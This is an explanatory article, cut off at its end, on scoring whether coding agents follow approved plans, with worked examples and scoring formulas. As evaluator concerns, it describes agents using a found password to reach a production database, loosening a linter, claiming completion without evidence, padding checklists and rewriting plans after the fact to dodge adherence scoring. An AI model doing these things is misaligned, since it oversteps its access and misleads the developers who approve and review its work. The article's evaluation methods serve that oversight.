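# Measuring whether coding agents follow their plans, separately from whether the plans are good

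## What plan adherence measures and what it leaves out

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files in a software repository and runs commands until it submits a result. Many agents write a plan before they change any code, and a person may approve that plan and then leave the agent to work unattended. If the finished code passes its tests, it behaves as the tests require, but the agent may have reached that result without following the approved plan. Plan adherence is the degree to which the agent's actions carry out the steps of the plan, regardless of whether the plan is good.

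A constructed example makes the difference concrete. A company's nightly sales report crashes whenever a customer's record has no time zone. Elsewhere the company's code treats a missing time zone as UTC. The agent proposes four steps, and a developer approves them:

1. Read `report.py` and find the line that crashes.
2. Write a test that fails for a customer with no time zone.
3. Change `report.py` so that a missing time zone counts as UTC.
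4. Run the new test and the existing tests.

### How an agent runs, and where the plan sits

Most coding agents run in a loop. The model reasons about what to do next, takes one action, such as opening a file or running a test, and reads the output. It then repeats the process with that output added to its context, the text it works from. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Evaluators score adherence from the trajectory, the ordered record of actions and tool outputs.

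A stated plan is either declared or instructed. The agent writes a declared plan itself, as it did with the four steps above, while an instructed plan comes from a person, a prompt or another program. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied instructed plans in the coding agent SWE-agent. Its system prompt, the text that the model receives before the task, lays out a standard order of work: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it, and validate the patch.

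Usually nothing forces an agent to follow its plan, whether the plan was instructed or declared. Liu and colleagues describe the instructed plan as advisory. The model chooses each step based on everything in its context, where pages of error messages and file contents may follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in declared plans. In one of its set-ups, a model writes a plan and passes it to an ordinary ReAct loop, where the plan is available as text but does not determine the next action. On real bug reports, at most about a quarter of these runs carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order.

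### Adherence, quality and success

Task success is whether the final result passes the task's tests. Plan quality is how well the written plan suits the goal, the tools and what the planner could know at the time. Plan adherence is how closely the agent's actions follow the active plan, which is the version in force when the agent acts, including any recorded revisions. Any difference between the actions and the active plan counts as a deviation, but the term doesn't imply that the agent was at fault.

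An agent can follow a plan or depart from it, whether the plan is good or poor. Suppose that in the poor version of the plan, step 3 is instead to catch the error and skip the customer.

| Plan | Execution | What happens to the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Faithful | The agent carries out all four steps, and the customer appears with UTC times. |
| Good | Unfaithful | The agent writes no test and changes the company's shared date library instead of `report.py`, which alters other reports too. |
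| Poor | Faithful | The agent skips the customer as planned; the crash ends, and the customer is missing from the report. |
| Poor | Unfaithful | The agent ignores step 3 and uses UTC, and the report comes out right. |

A test that checks only whether the report finishes would pass in every row. Oota and colleagues start from the same problem. When a run goes wrong, final task success doesn't show whether the agent strayed from its plan or faithfully followed a plan that didn't suit the task. In the last row, deviating from the plan rescued the report, so a low adherence score does not necessarily mean the agent did badly, though an agent can also leave a poor plan for something worse.

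*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines plan quality and plan adherence separately. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework divides an agent's work into goal, plan and action and scores the links between them. Plan Quality scores the link from goal to plan. The best plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable subtasks, picks the most suitable tool for each and balances its level of detail. Plan Adherence scores the link from plan to action by checking whether the trajectory corresponds to each planned or replanned step, "independent of plan quality". In the paper's example, an agent strictly follows a plan that does not solve the user's request, so its adherence is high but its plan quality is low. Goal Fulfillment measures whether the completed work satisfies the user, which involves more than passing a test set.

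Jia and colleagues use a separate judge for each measure, a language model that scores a trajectory against written criteria. On one test set, the judges together identified 95% of the errors that people had labelled. The adherence judge can only score a trajectory if the plan is in the record. The 31 coding trajectories in their data came from an agent that recorded no explicit plan, so Jia and colleagues did not score Plan Adherence or Plan Quality for those runs. Their evidence on the adherence judge therefore comes from agents that search the web to answer research questions.

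Plan adherence also doesn't measure how well the agent carries out each step. The framework has a separate measure, Tool Calling, for invalid parameters, unmet preconditions and misread output. In the time-zone example, the agent could follow step 4 by running the tests but misread a failure as a pass.

Researchers agree less about how to treat actions that belong to no step. When Oota and colleagues check whether a run kept the plan's order, they allow other actions between the steps. Liu and colleagues use a phase-level metric, plan compliance, which falls when the agent enters a phase outside the plan, although they write that extra actions are "not necessarily negative". An agent that runs the repository's existing tests therefore loses points unless the plan includes that phase, even though many developers would call running them good practice. Readers need to know which convention an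 adherence figure uses.

Evaluators of social programmes met the same problem decades earlier. In a 1969 article that Caro (1971) reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research*, Edward Suchman distinguished "program failure", where a programme does not bring about the intermediate change it aims at, from "theory failure", where the change comes about but the hoped-for benefit does not follow. In one of his examples, an obesity clinic, an evaluation can show whether attendance leads to weight loss, but medical research has to establish whether weight loss reduces heart disease. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, added that a programme's failure to produce its intermediate change also gives grounds to doubt the theory behind it. Likewise, if the agent abandons step 3 because `report.py` turns out to contain no date handling, that deviation is evidence against the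 plan.

### Standing rules and authorized scope

Plans, standing rules and authorized scope are different constraints, and an agent can respect one while violating another. A plan lists what the agent will do in one task. A standing rule, such as never using the network or never editing generated files, applies to every action in every task. Authorized scope is the set of files, systems and accounts that the agent may touch.

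Suppose the company's existing tests contact a live payment service, and a standing rule forbids network access. Running those tests follows step 4 but breaks the rule. The agent could also depart from the plan without breaking any rule, for example by adding a line about the fix to the project's changelog. Staying in scope is separate from both following the plan and obeying the rules. To find the cause of the crash in step 1, the agent might query the production database with a password it found in a configuration file. The query serves the purpose of the step, but nobody gave the agent access. An evaluator who scored only adherence would mark down the changelog entry and might well accept the database query.

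The same system prompt may contain both an instructed plan and standing rules, so the evaluator has to tell them apart by their content rather than their location. The agent is done with a plan step after carrying it out, but it must follow a rule until the run ends.

Jia and colleagues score obedience to system instructions under Logical Consistency, separately from Plan Adherence, and put instructions about which tools to use under Tool Selection. Separating instructions from plans is sensible, but Logical Consistency and Plan Adherence still overlap. Logical Consistency also covers whether the agent completed the to-do items it set itself, and an agent's to-do list is often its declared plan, so one skipped item can lower both scores. Anyone who borrows the framework should decide beforehand where a skipped to-do item counts.

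### Why score adherence by itself

One reason to measure adherence separately from plan quality is that bad plans and bad execution need different fixes. Suppose the sales report is still wrong after the run. If the agent faithfully followed a plan to skip the customer, following the plan more closely would only leave the customer out more reliably. The fix is to give the planner better information or review the plan more closely. If the agent departed from a sound plan, a better plan is unlikely to help. Jia and colleagues criticize existing catalogues of agent failures because sorting failures by symptom can conflate a bad plan with bad execution.

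Liu and colleagues describe a SWE-agent run in which the agent read the code, wrote a patch and submitted it, skipping the reproduction test and validation that its instructions called for. The patch did not resolve the issue. They attribute the poor patch to the skipped phases, but one run cannot establish this, since the agent might have written the same patch after writing the test. The trajectory still gives a developer a place to look first. Determining whether adherence improves results in general requires controlled comparisons.

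The adherence score is useful to the person who approved the plan even when the result is right. The developer in the example approved a change to `report.py`, perhaps quickly, because only one report was at stake. If the agent changes the shared date library instead, the approval doesn't cover that change, and somebody has to check every report that uses the library. The tests for the sales report may pass either way. A low adherence score is a sign that the approval may not cover the work and that the patch needs a fresh review. A high score means that the earlier review of the plan still applies, although the patch could be incorrect.

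Liu and colleagues also hope to use adherence to detect solutions that a model remembers from its training data. An agent that pastes in a memorized patch can pass the tests without searching the code or reproducing the bug, and those steps will be missing from its trajectory. High adherence is only weak evidence against memorization, though, because a model that remembers the fix can still open the files and write the test first, as it would if it were working the problem out.

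### The SWE-bench task sets and their present standing

Much of the research on plans in coding uses SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of tasks drawn from the history of real repositories. In Verified, the agent receives the text of a GitHub issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The others are regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI selected Verified's 500 issues, which come from 12 open-source Python repositories, in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Pro has longer tasks from public and private repositories, and its public part contains 731 tasks.

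Neither set now reliably measures the newest models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the issue did not contain, so many valid patches failed. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The research organization Epoch AI now labels the set "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

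OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the share of public tasks that frontier models passed had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In the public part, an automated review with human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes.

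Scores on either set cannot rank current models, but they can still help to compare plan settings. Liu and colleagues ran the same four models on the same issues under eight settings, including the standard plan, no plan and a plan with its phases reordered. A task whose tests reject every reasonable patch will fail under all eight, which shrinks the differences between settings without favouring any of them. Memorized fixes are a bigger problem because a model that has memorized the patch gains little from a plan, so the comparison may understate what a plan contributes on unfamiliar code.

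## Fixing the plan before the run is scored

An adherence score measures how closely an agent's actions match its plan, so the evaluator has to decide what the plan was before looking at what the agent did. The plan may be hard to find in long reasoning, rewritten halfway through the task, or never written at all. How the evaluator handles these cases can raise or lower the score even if the agent's behaviour is the same.

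### The worked example: an empty date

From here on, the examples use a constructed bug fix in which more can go wrong than in the sales report. A date parser, a function that turns text into a date, crashes when the text is empty. The agent declares a plan of five steps, and a developer approves it:

1. Read the parser and the functions that call it.
2. Write a test that reproduces the crash.
3. Make the parser return `None`, Python's value for "no value", when the input is empty.
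4. Run the new test and the existing test suite.
5. Update the changelog.

Two runs start from this plan. In run A, the agent does steps 1, 3 and 2, in that order. It runs only the new test, loosens a setting in the linter (a program that checks code for style and likely mistakes), and stops. In run B, the agent does all five steps in order.

The plan itself is flawed. The functions that call the parser need a date, so returning `None` moves the crash from the parser to those functions. No existing test covers this, and run B ends with every test passing.

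### Turning the plan into a checklist

The evaluator begins by finding the plan. An instructed plan is usually in the system prompt. A declared plan may be a message to the user, a to-do list, a file in the repository or a few sentences of reasoning. Jia and colleagues tell their judge to take the first section labelled as a plan or, if there is none, to look through the agent's reasoning and to-do lists. If the judge still finds no plan, it must answer "I cannot find a plan."

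Their prompt also forbids the judge to fill gaps in the plan from the execution. Without that rule, someone reading run A might infer that the agent had meant to read, patch and test, and then find that it had followed this plan perfectly. But the judge reads the plan and the actions in the same call, so only the instruction prevents it from using the actions to fill in the plan. It is safer to extract the plan in a separate pass that leaves out the tool calls, and to give the scorer only the finished checklist and the trajectory.

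An agent may also lose access to a plan that appears only in its reasoning. By default, Oota and colleagues did not pass a model's earlier thinking back to it on later turns, so an agent that planned only in its thinking could no longer read its plan when it chose its next action. The evaluator can still score such a run, but a low score may reflect the software around the model more than the model itself.

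Next, the evaluator saves a time-stamped copy of the plan where the agent cannot write to it, if possible before the agent's first edit. This matters because the agent may change its plan during the run. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, has the agent keep its plan in a file and requires the agent to revise it as the work proceeds. After the run, the file contains only the last version. The guide also tells the agent to commit its work frequently, so the repository's history may hold earlier versions, but only those the agent committed.

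The progress checklist in such a file can be especially misleading because the guide lets the agent split a half-finished task into a done part and a remaining part. If the agent in run A had kept a list like this, it could have split step 4 and ticked "run the new test", raising its tally from three of five to four of six without any further work. The evaluator should count against the saved copy.

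The evaluator then splits the plan into steps that can be checked separately. Oota and colleagues ask their adherence judge to break the plan into executable units. Where the plan has goals with smaller tasks beneath them, the judge scores only the lowest-level tasks, because scoring the goals too would count the same work twice. Plans written as prose, which the Codex guide prefers, take more interpretation than numbered lists. A language model can split the plan, but it should do so only once, and every run that starts from that plan should use the same list.

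The evaluator removes text that calls for no action. Oota and colleagues drop explanatory and motivational sentences, which would include "The parser is fragile." A sentence like "Don't change the parser's name" also describes no step, but the evaluator should keep it on the separate list of standing rules.

For each remaining step, the evaluator writes down what evidence will show that the agent carried it out. This has to happen before anyone reads the trajectory, because an agent's closing message can be persuasive. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, list unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures. Oota and colleagues tell their judge to look for concrete actions or observations and not to infer that a step happened because the task succeeded. For the date parser, the evidence might look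 like this:

| Step | Evidence that the agent did it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the code | Tool output showing the parser and every function that calls it | A search result that lists only file names |
| 2. Write the test | A new test that gives the parser empty input and crashes on the original code | A message announcing the test |
| 3. Change the parser | A code change that makes the parser return `None` for empty input | A comment describing the change |
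| 4. Run the tests | Output from the new test and the whole existing suite, after the last change to the parser | "All tests pass" in the closing message |
| 5. Update the changelog | A new entry about the fix in the changelog file | A summary in the closing message |

The plan doesn't name the callers in step 1, so the evaluator needs to find them beforehand by searching the original code. The trajectory can then show that the agent opened the right code, but it can't prove that the agent understood it. Step 4 only asks the agent to run the tests, so it counts as done even if they fail.

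The wording of step 2 can change run A's score. If the step required a test run that failed before the fix, run A would miss it, because the agent wrote the test after changing the parser. The evaluator would then penalize one reversal twice, as a missing step and as a wrong order. Under the table's wording, the evaluator instead runs the new test on the original code, which shows whether it reproduces the crash no matter when the agent wrote it. Liu and colleagues label a new test as reproduction only if the agent creates or runs it before editing the application code, and as validation if it comes after the patch. By their rule, run A contains no reproduction. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the run can choose the result.

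Last, the evaluator marks the steps that can't be scored. "Consider whether the callers can cope with an empty date" may be good advice, but an agent can follow it without leaving a trace. A conditional step, such as "If the suite fails, repair the failures", can't be scored when the suite passes. Oota and colleagues set aside units that involve no executable action. They also exclude runs in which their matching rules have nothing to match, and report those runs separately. Wherever possible, the evaluator should mark a step as unscorable from its wording alone. Otherwise a run in which the agent carried out nothing could be excluded as impossible to match, which would raise the average. The evaluator should report the share of unscorable steps next to the score, because if eight of a plan's ten steps are unscorable, the score is based on only two.

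### How large a step should be

Liu and colleagues use four very large steps, or phases: navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. Any inspection of files counts as navigation, and a phase counts as covered if it appears once. The labels are easy to apply, and two annotators and the automatic labelling agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions. But the labels leave out most of what happens within a phase. An agent that opened the parser and none of its callers would get the same credit for navigation as one that read them all, although reading the callers would reveal this plan's flaw. In run A, the new test is enough to cover validation, even though the agent didn't run the existing suite.

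Very small steps cause other problems. Suppose the evaluator splits the plan into single tool calls, such as opening a file or searching for a function. An agent that prints the relevant lines instead of opening the file would miss a step even though it learned the same thing. Small steps can also give reading too much weight in the score. If nine steps concern reading and one concerns the fix, an agent could score 90% without trying to fix the bug.

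The evaluator doesn't fully control step size, because models divide their own plans unevenly. Oota and colleagues print several plans from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One plan treats "Go to that location and take the pillow" as a single step, while another splits going to the countertop and taking the mug into two. The evaluator has to convert the plans to a common step size before comparing their scores, or report results separately by plan length.

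Measures that require the agent to complete the whole plan are especially sensitive to this. If an agent had an independent 0.9 probability of carrying out each step, it would complete a four-step plan 66% of the time, but only 43% of the time if the same work were divided into eight steps. In Oota and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, ordinary ReAct loops followed 13–26% of four- or five-step plans in full and in order, depending on the model, and 4–16% of six- or seven-step plans. Longer plans probably also go with harder tasks, so the number of steps alone may not explain the drop.

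Averages that give partial credit for a plan have the same problem. Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 on the same tasks with several kinds of plan. With a fixed plan made in advance, it completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps and scored 0.30. When it broke the plan into subgoals and smaller tasks, it completed an average of 2.0 out of 13.7 steps and scored 0.16. The second score is about half the first, even though the agent finished more steps. Because those steps were smaller, neither the scores nor the step counts show which set-up got more of the planned work done.

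A sensible step is the smallest piece of work that leaves its own observable result and that a reviewer would want to know was missing. By that standard, steps 1 and 4 of the date-parser plan could each be split in two. They stay whole here because the developer approved five steps, and a step counts as done only if all the evidence in its row is present. Step 4 is therefore not done in run A, although half of it happened. The evaluator should note which half, so that a reader can tell a skipped suite from a run with no tests at all.

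### Runs with no visible plan

An evaluator will often find no plan, and some evaluation software then gives the run full marks. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* documentation describes a metric that takes the plan from the agent's thinking or reasoning and passes the run with a score of 1 if there is none. In one of its modes, the judge can answer that the agent states no plan, which the metric treats as not applicable but still reports as a 1. DeepEval's separate plan quality metric works the same way, so an agent that never plans gets top scores both for its plan and for following it.

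Nous, an evaluation framework with public source code, makes the same choice in version 0.3.0 of its nous-judge package. The prompt instructs the judge model to give 1.0, as the "benefit of the doubt", when the agent stated no explicit plan. But when the agent's messages are missing, the code returns no score. The package could also leave runs without an explicit plan unscored.

Giving full marks by default to runs with no visible plan can raise an agent's average adherence when it states fewer plans. Suppose an agent states a plan in 60 of 100 runs, and its adherence in those runs averages 0.70. With full marks for the other 40, its overall average is (60 × 0.70 + 40 × 1.00) / 100 = 0.82. If it instead states a plan in only 40 runs and still averages 0.70 on them, the overall average rises to (40 × 0.70 + 60 × 1.00) / 100 = 0.88, and it would reach 1.00 if the agent stated no plans at all.

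Giving these runs a zero would be just as arbitrary. It would lower the first average to 0.42 and treat agents that had no plan the same as agents that ignored theirs.

Jia and colleagues did better by not scoring adherence in their SWE-bench runs that had no plan. They also left it unscored for a commercial data-analysis agent whose recorded trajectories did not include its planning steps at the time. Similarly, a tutorial for the evaluation library TruLens adds judges for plan quality and adherence because the tutorial's agent writes an explicit plan with a to-do tool.

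The evaluator should therefore record adherence as "not applicable" for runs without a plan and count those runs separately, for example "adherence 0.70 over 60 runs, no plan found in 40". If the team requires a plan for every task, the second count is the number of runs that broke that requirement. The 0.70 describes only the runs with plans, and an agent might write plans mainly for difficult tasks or mainly for easy ones, so it is fairer to compare two agents on tasks where both wrote a plan.

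The count also needs a breakdown by cause, because the agent may have written no plan, the logging may have left it out, or the search may have missed it. DeepEval warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace doesn't expose the agent's reasoning. Reading a sample of the raw logs will usually show which cause applies. Some cases will be borderline. A test in the nous-judge code uses "I will first read the file, then edit it" as its example of a stated plan, but another evaluator might reasonably find that not detailed enough to score. The minimum that counts as a plan therefore has to be set before scoring starts.

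When an agent has no plan to follow, comparing its run with a standard way of working gives useful evidence about the model's habits but doesn't measure adherence. Liu and colleagues removed the plan from SWE-agent's prompt and checked which of the four usual phases still appeared. Devstral-small followed most of the standard sequence, while two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

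### Plans that change during the run

Agents often have good reason to change a plan. In a different run on the date parser, the agent might read the callers in step 1, notice that they need a date, and rewrite step 3 so that the parser still returns `None` but every caller handles it. The edits to the callers would then deviate from the original plan but follow the active one. The developer who approved the original plan needs to see the run compared with that plan, to check whether the approval still covers the work. Someone debugging the agent will care more about the comparison with the active plan, which shows whether the agent does what it most recently said it would do. The evaluator should report both comparisons when a plan has changed.

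Both published judge prompts use the active plan rather than comparing the whole run with the original. Jia and colleagues have their judge compare the agent's actions with the initial plan until the first revision, then with each new version. Oota and colleagues tell their judge not to penalize an agent for leaving out steps that a valid revision replaced.

Scoring an agent only against its active plan leaves a large loophole. Suppose the agent in run A had rewritten its plan just before each departure: first to change the parser before writing the test, then to run only the new test, then to loosen the linter and drop the changelog. Its actions would have been the same, but they would all have matched the active plan. An agent that rewrites its plan after every step has almost no opportunity to deviate, and in Oota and colleagues' SWE-bench tests, agents that could revise the remaining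 plan after each step scored a perfect 1.000. Frequent replanning may be what an agent's designers intended, as in the web research system that Jia and colleagues studied, where the search agent updates its plan after at most four tool calls. But a perfect score for such an agent means little unless it is reported with the number of revisions and what happened to the original steps.

The evaluator also needs a rule for what counts as a revision. A valid one records when the agent made it, why, which steps it replaces and, where the team requires it, who approved it. For the run in which the agent noticed the callers, the entry could read:

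| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:42, before any edit to the parser or its callers |
| Reason | One caller subtracts the parsed date from today's date and would crash on `None` |
| Steps replaced | Step 3 becomes "Make the parser return `None` for empty input and make every caller handle it" |
| Approval | The developer agreed at 10:47, before the first edit, because the new step changes more files |

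The time of a revision matters because an agent can act first and then change the plan to match. A revision should apply only to later actions, and the evaluator should score earlier ones against the version in force when the agent took them. The reason for a revision should refer to something in the trajectory, such as an error message or a piece of code. Jia and colleagues' plan quality judge checks the outputs before each new plan for that trigger and whether it justified the change.

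The evaluator compares the old version of the plan with the new one to list the replaced steps. *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract*, a tianpan.co blog post that offers engineering advice without data, recommends logging that difference each time the plan changes. It points out that dropping a check on a customer's consent and swapping two lookups look the same in a log that shows only the latest plan.

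The Codex guide covers most of the entry. It tells the agent to log each decision with its rationale, date and author, and to add a note to the plan describing every change and the reason for it. The guide doesn't include approval, which makes sense because it is meant for long unattended runs and tells the agent to resolve ambiguities itself and go on to the next milestone without asking. A team whose developers approve plans needs its own rule for approving changes, such as requiring a new approval whenever a revision removes a test or touches files that the approved steps did not mention.

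If an entry lacks a required part, the earlier version of the plan stays active and the evaluator counts the changed actions as deviations. The evaluator also counts changes that the agent never announces. In an example from the tianpan.co post, the plan is to ask the user if a search returns nothing, but the agent quietly calls another tool and returns a guess. A change is harder to classify if the agent explains it only in passing in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues' rubric allows full marks for a deviation, even without a new plan, if the agent justified it explicitly and unforeseen external factors caused it. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to blame the agent. If the measure isn't meant to assign blame, it is cleaner to record the deviation together with the agent's reason.

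Some later copies of a plan are repeats, not revisions. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, the software repeated the plan in the agent's context every five steps as a reminder. Jia and colleagues' extraction rule treats every labelled plan after the first as a new one, so it would count each reminder as a revision. Comparing each copy's text with the previous version removes these false revisions. Runs A and B contain no revisions, so the original five steps stay active from the first action to the last in both.

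## Scoring steps, order and phases by rule

Once the evaluator has saved the plan, split it into steps and written down what counts as evidence for each, a program can do most of the scoring. Fixed rules always give the same trajectory the same score, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. But the score depends heavily on the rule. Published rules score run A of the date parser anywhere from 0.20 to 0.83, and one penalizes run B for running tests that its plan required.

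Most of these rules compare two sequences, so the evaluator first groups the agent's actions into events the size of a plan step. If the agent opened eight files to carry out step 1, those eight actions become one event. The plan and run B then both become the sequence 1 2 3 4 5. Run A becomes 1 3 2 4′ L, where 4′ is the half-finished step 4 (the agent ran only the new test) and L is the loosened linter setting.

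### Coverage

The simplest score is coverage, the share of planned steps that the agent carried out. In run A the agent read the code, changed the parser and wrote the test, so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. Run B's coverage is 1.

An evaluator could give half credit for step 4, which would raise run A to 3.5/5 = 0.7, but the half is a guess. The new test is only one, and the existing suite may hold hundreds, so by number of tests the agent did almost none of step 4. Someone who cares mainly about the crash might say it did most of the step. Keeping 0.6 is simpler and follows the rule that a step counts only when all its evidence is present.

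There are two ways to average coverage over many runs, and they can give very different results. Suppose an agent finishes all three steps of one plan and two of the ten steps of another. The mean of the two coverages is 60%, but the agent finished only 5 of the 13 steps overall, or 38%. The first figure weights every task equally, while the second gives more weight to long plans. Neither shows how often the agent finished a whole plan. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, working from a plan fixed in advance, completed 87% of its steps on average but the whole plan in only 59% of tasks.

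Coverage also ignores order and extra actions. An agent that changed the parser before reading any code would still score 1 if it then did everything else. The loosened linter setting has no effect on run A's score, which would still be 0.6 if the agent had deleted the linter's configuration.

### Comparing position by position

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent design and evaluation, gives a formula that does take order into account. It compares the first action with the first step, the second action with the second step, and so on:

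adherence = (number of positions where the action equals the planned step) / min(T, M)

Here T is the number of actions and M is the number of planned steps, so the comparison stops at the end of the shorter sequence. In run A, the first position matches. The second and third don't, because the agent swapped the test and the patch. The fourth matches only if the half-finished step counts. The fifth doesn't match, because the agent made the linter edit where the plan has the changelog. Run A therefore scores 1/5 = 0.2, or 2/5 = 0.4 if the half-finished step counts.

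The formula has two serious faults. If an agent checks which version of Python is installed and then carries out all five steps perfectly, that one harmless action shifts every step by one position, so no position matches and the score is 0. If another agent reads the code and stops, the formula compares only one position, which matches, so the score is 1. Dividing by the length of the plan instead of the shorter length would cut the second agent's score to 0.2, but the first agent's would still be 0.

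The first fault shows up quickly in real trajectories. Oota and colleagues print an ALFWorld plan with six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent did all of this in order, but the mug wasn't on the first countertop, so it had to visit a second. After that extra visit, none of the agent's actions are in the same position as the matching steps in the plan, so the formula gives 1/6.

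Xu introduces the formula only as a simple measure for cases where a reference plan exists. It is reasonable for a fixed script, such as a release procedure, in which each step is a single command and no other command may run. Xu's description in words also covers whether the actions form a sensible plan, but the formula doesn't measure plan quality.

### Matching in order while allowing extra actions

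The obvious fix is to let the program skip actions that belong to no step. Oota and colleagues do this in their rule-based verifier, which checks whether an agent kept to its declared plan. The verifier drops text that calls for no action, then uses rules written for each benchmark to look for actions that match each remaining step in intent and target. In the mug example, the step "Put mug in coffeemachine" matches the action "move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1" because both put the same object in the same place. For step 3 of the date-parser plan, the intent would be to edit and the target would be the parser's file.

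Next the verifier matches steps to actions, keeping both in order. A run passes only if every scorable step has a match. In the mug run every step has one, and the second countertop doesn't affect the result.

Dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones, finds the best such assignment. Let best(i, j) be the largest number of the first i steps that can match, in order, among the first j actions. The usual recurrence sets it to the largest of three numbers:

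- best(i − 1, j), which leaves step i unmatched;
- best(i, j − 1), which ignores action j;
- best(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, available only if step i matches action j.

For run A, counting the half-finished step as a match, the program fills in this table from the top left:

| Steps considered | After 1 (read) | After 3 (patch) | After 2 (write test) | After 4′ (run new test) | After L (linter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
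| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom right cell shows that three of the five steps match in order, and run A fails. If the half-finished step doesn't count, only two match.

Oota and colleagues chose this method over greedy matching, which gives each step the first suitable action it finds and can undercount matches. If an agent did steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 and then wrote the test (step 2) last, a greedy program would match step 1, jump to the end of the run for step 2, and have no actions left to match the other three. It would count two matches when four are possible. The two methods still give the same pass-or-fail verdict, as long as each match is a plain yes or no.

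The verdict is strict, since an agent that forgets the changelog and an agent that ignores the whole plan both fail, so the evaluator should also publish the number of matches. The verifier is lenient in other ways. It checks the structure of a run but not whether each action worked, so a failed edit command could still match step 3. The evidence table for the date parser is stricter, because it requires a code change that makes the parser return `None`. The verifier also depends on its matching rules, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts often disputed those rules, though they disagreed with each other about as much.

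Oota and colleagues treat order as not applicable to plans that list alternatives, such as two places where the bug might be. They also don't run the verifier on agents whose software hands out the steps one at a time, because the software's records establish the order. Those records show that the software issued a step, but not that the agent finished it. The DeepSeek-V4 runs that completed the whole plan in 59% of tasks used software of this kind.

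### Alignment: counting skipped steps and unplanned actions

Ordered matching doesn't penalize anything the agent does between the steps, so the linter edit still goes unrecorded. Process mining, a field that studies how organizations work from their software's event logs, has a method called alignment that counts both kinds of difference. Alignment is the usual technique for conformance checking, which tests, for example, whether a company's expense claims went through registration, examination, a ticket check and a decision, as the official procedure requires. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art.

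Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, define an alignment as a series of moves. A move in both means that the log and the procedure agree on a step. A move in the log alone is something that happened without being part of the procedure, and a move in the model alone is a step that the procedure requires but the log lacks. With plans, these are matched steps, unplanned actions and skipped steps. In the standard scheme a match costs 0 and each of the other two costs 1. The best alignment is the cheapest. Here is one for run A:

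| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | – | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 4′ | L | – |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total cost is 4. Van der Aalst and colleagues turn costs into a score between 0 and 1, called fitness, by comparing them with the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched)

Run A has five events and the plan has five steps, so the worst-case cost is 10 and the fitness is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Run B has a cost of 0 and scores 1. When the plan is a single fixed sequence and every mismatch has a cost of 1, the cost of the best alignment is always T + M − 2 × (steps matched in order), so the program from the previous method can compute it.

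Alignment also handles the two cases where the position-by-position formula fails. The agent that checks the Python version before a perfect run makes one deviation, the unplanned check, out of a possible 11 and scores 0.91. The agent that stops after step 1 makes four deviations, the skipped steps, out of a possible 6 and scores 0.33.

Run A's fitness equals its coverage only by coincidence, because coverage credits steps 1, 2 and 3, whereas this alignment matches steps 1, 3 and the half-finished step 4. If the half-finished step isn't allowed to match, its action and its step both count as mismatches, which raises the cost to 6 and lowers the fitness to 0.4. An evaluator can also assign a partial cost, as Van der Aalst and colleagues allow for similar activities, such as a casual and a thorough examination of the same claim. Assigning the half-finished step a cost of 1, midway between 0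 for a match and 2 for a complete miss, gives run A a total cost of 5 and a fitness of 0.5.

The list of moves is often more useful than the score because it shows the specific differences. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the unmatched moves as individual violations, either inserted or missing activities. But a step listed as skipped may only have been done late. In the table above, step 2 appears as skipped and the test appears again as an unplanned action, because the agent wrote the test late. Another alignment, whose penalties also total 4, matches the test and lists the patch as both skipped and unplanned. The method doesn't favour either alignment. Before reporting a step as skipped, the evaluator should check whether it also appears as an unplanned action.

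#### Choosing the costs

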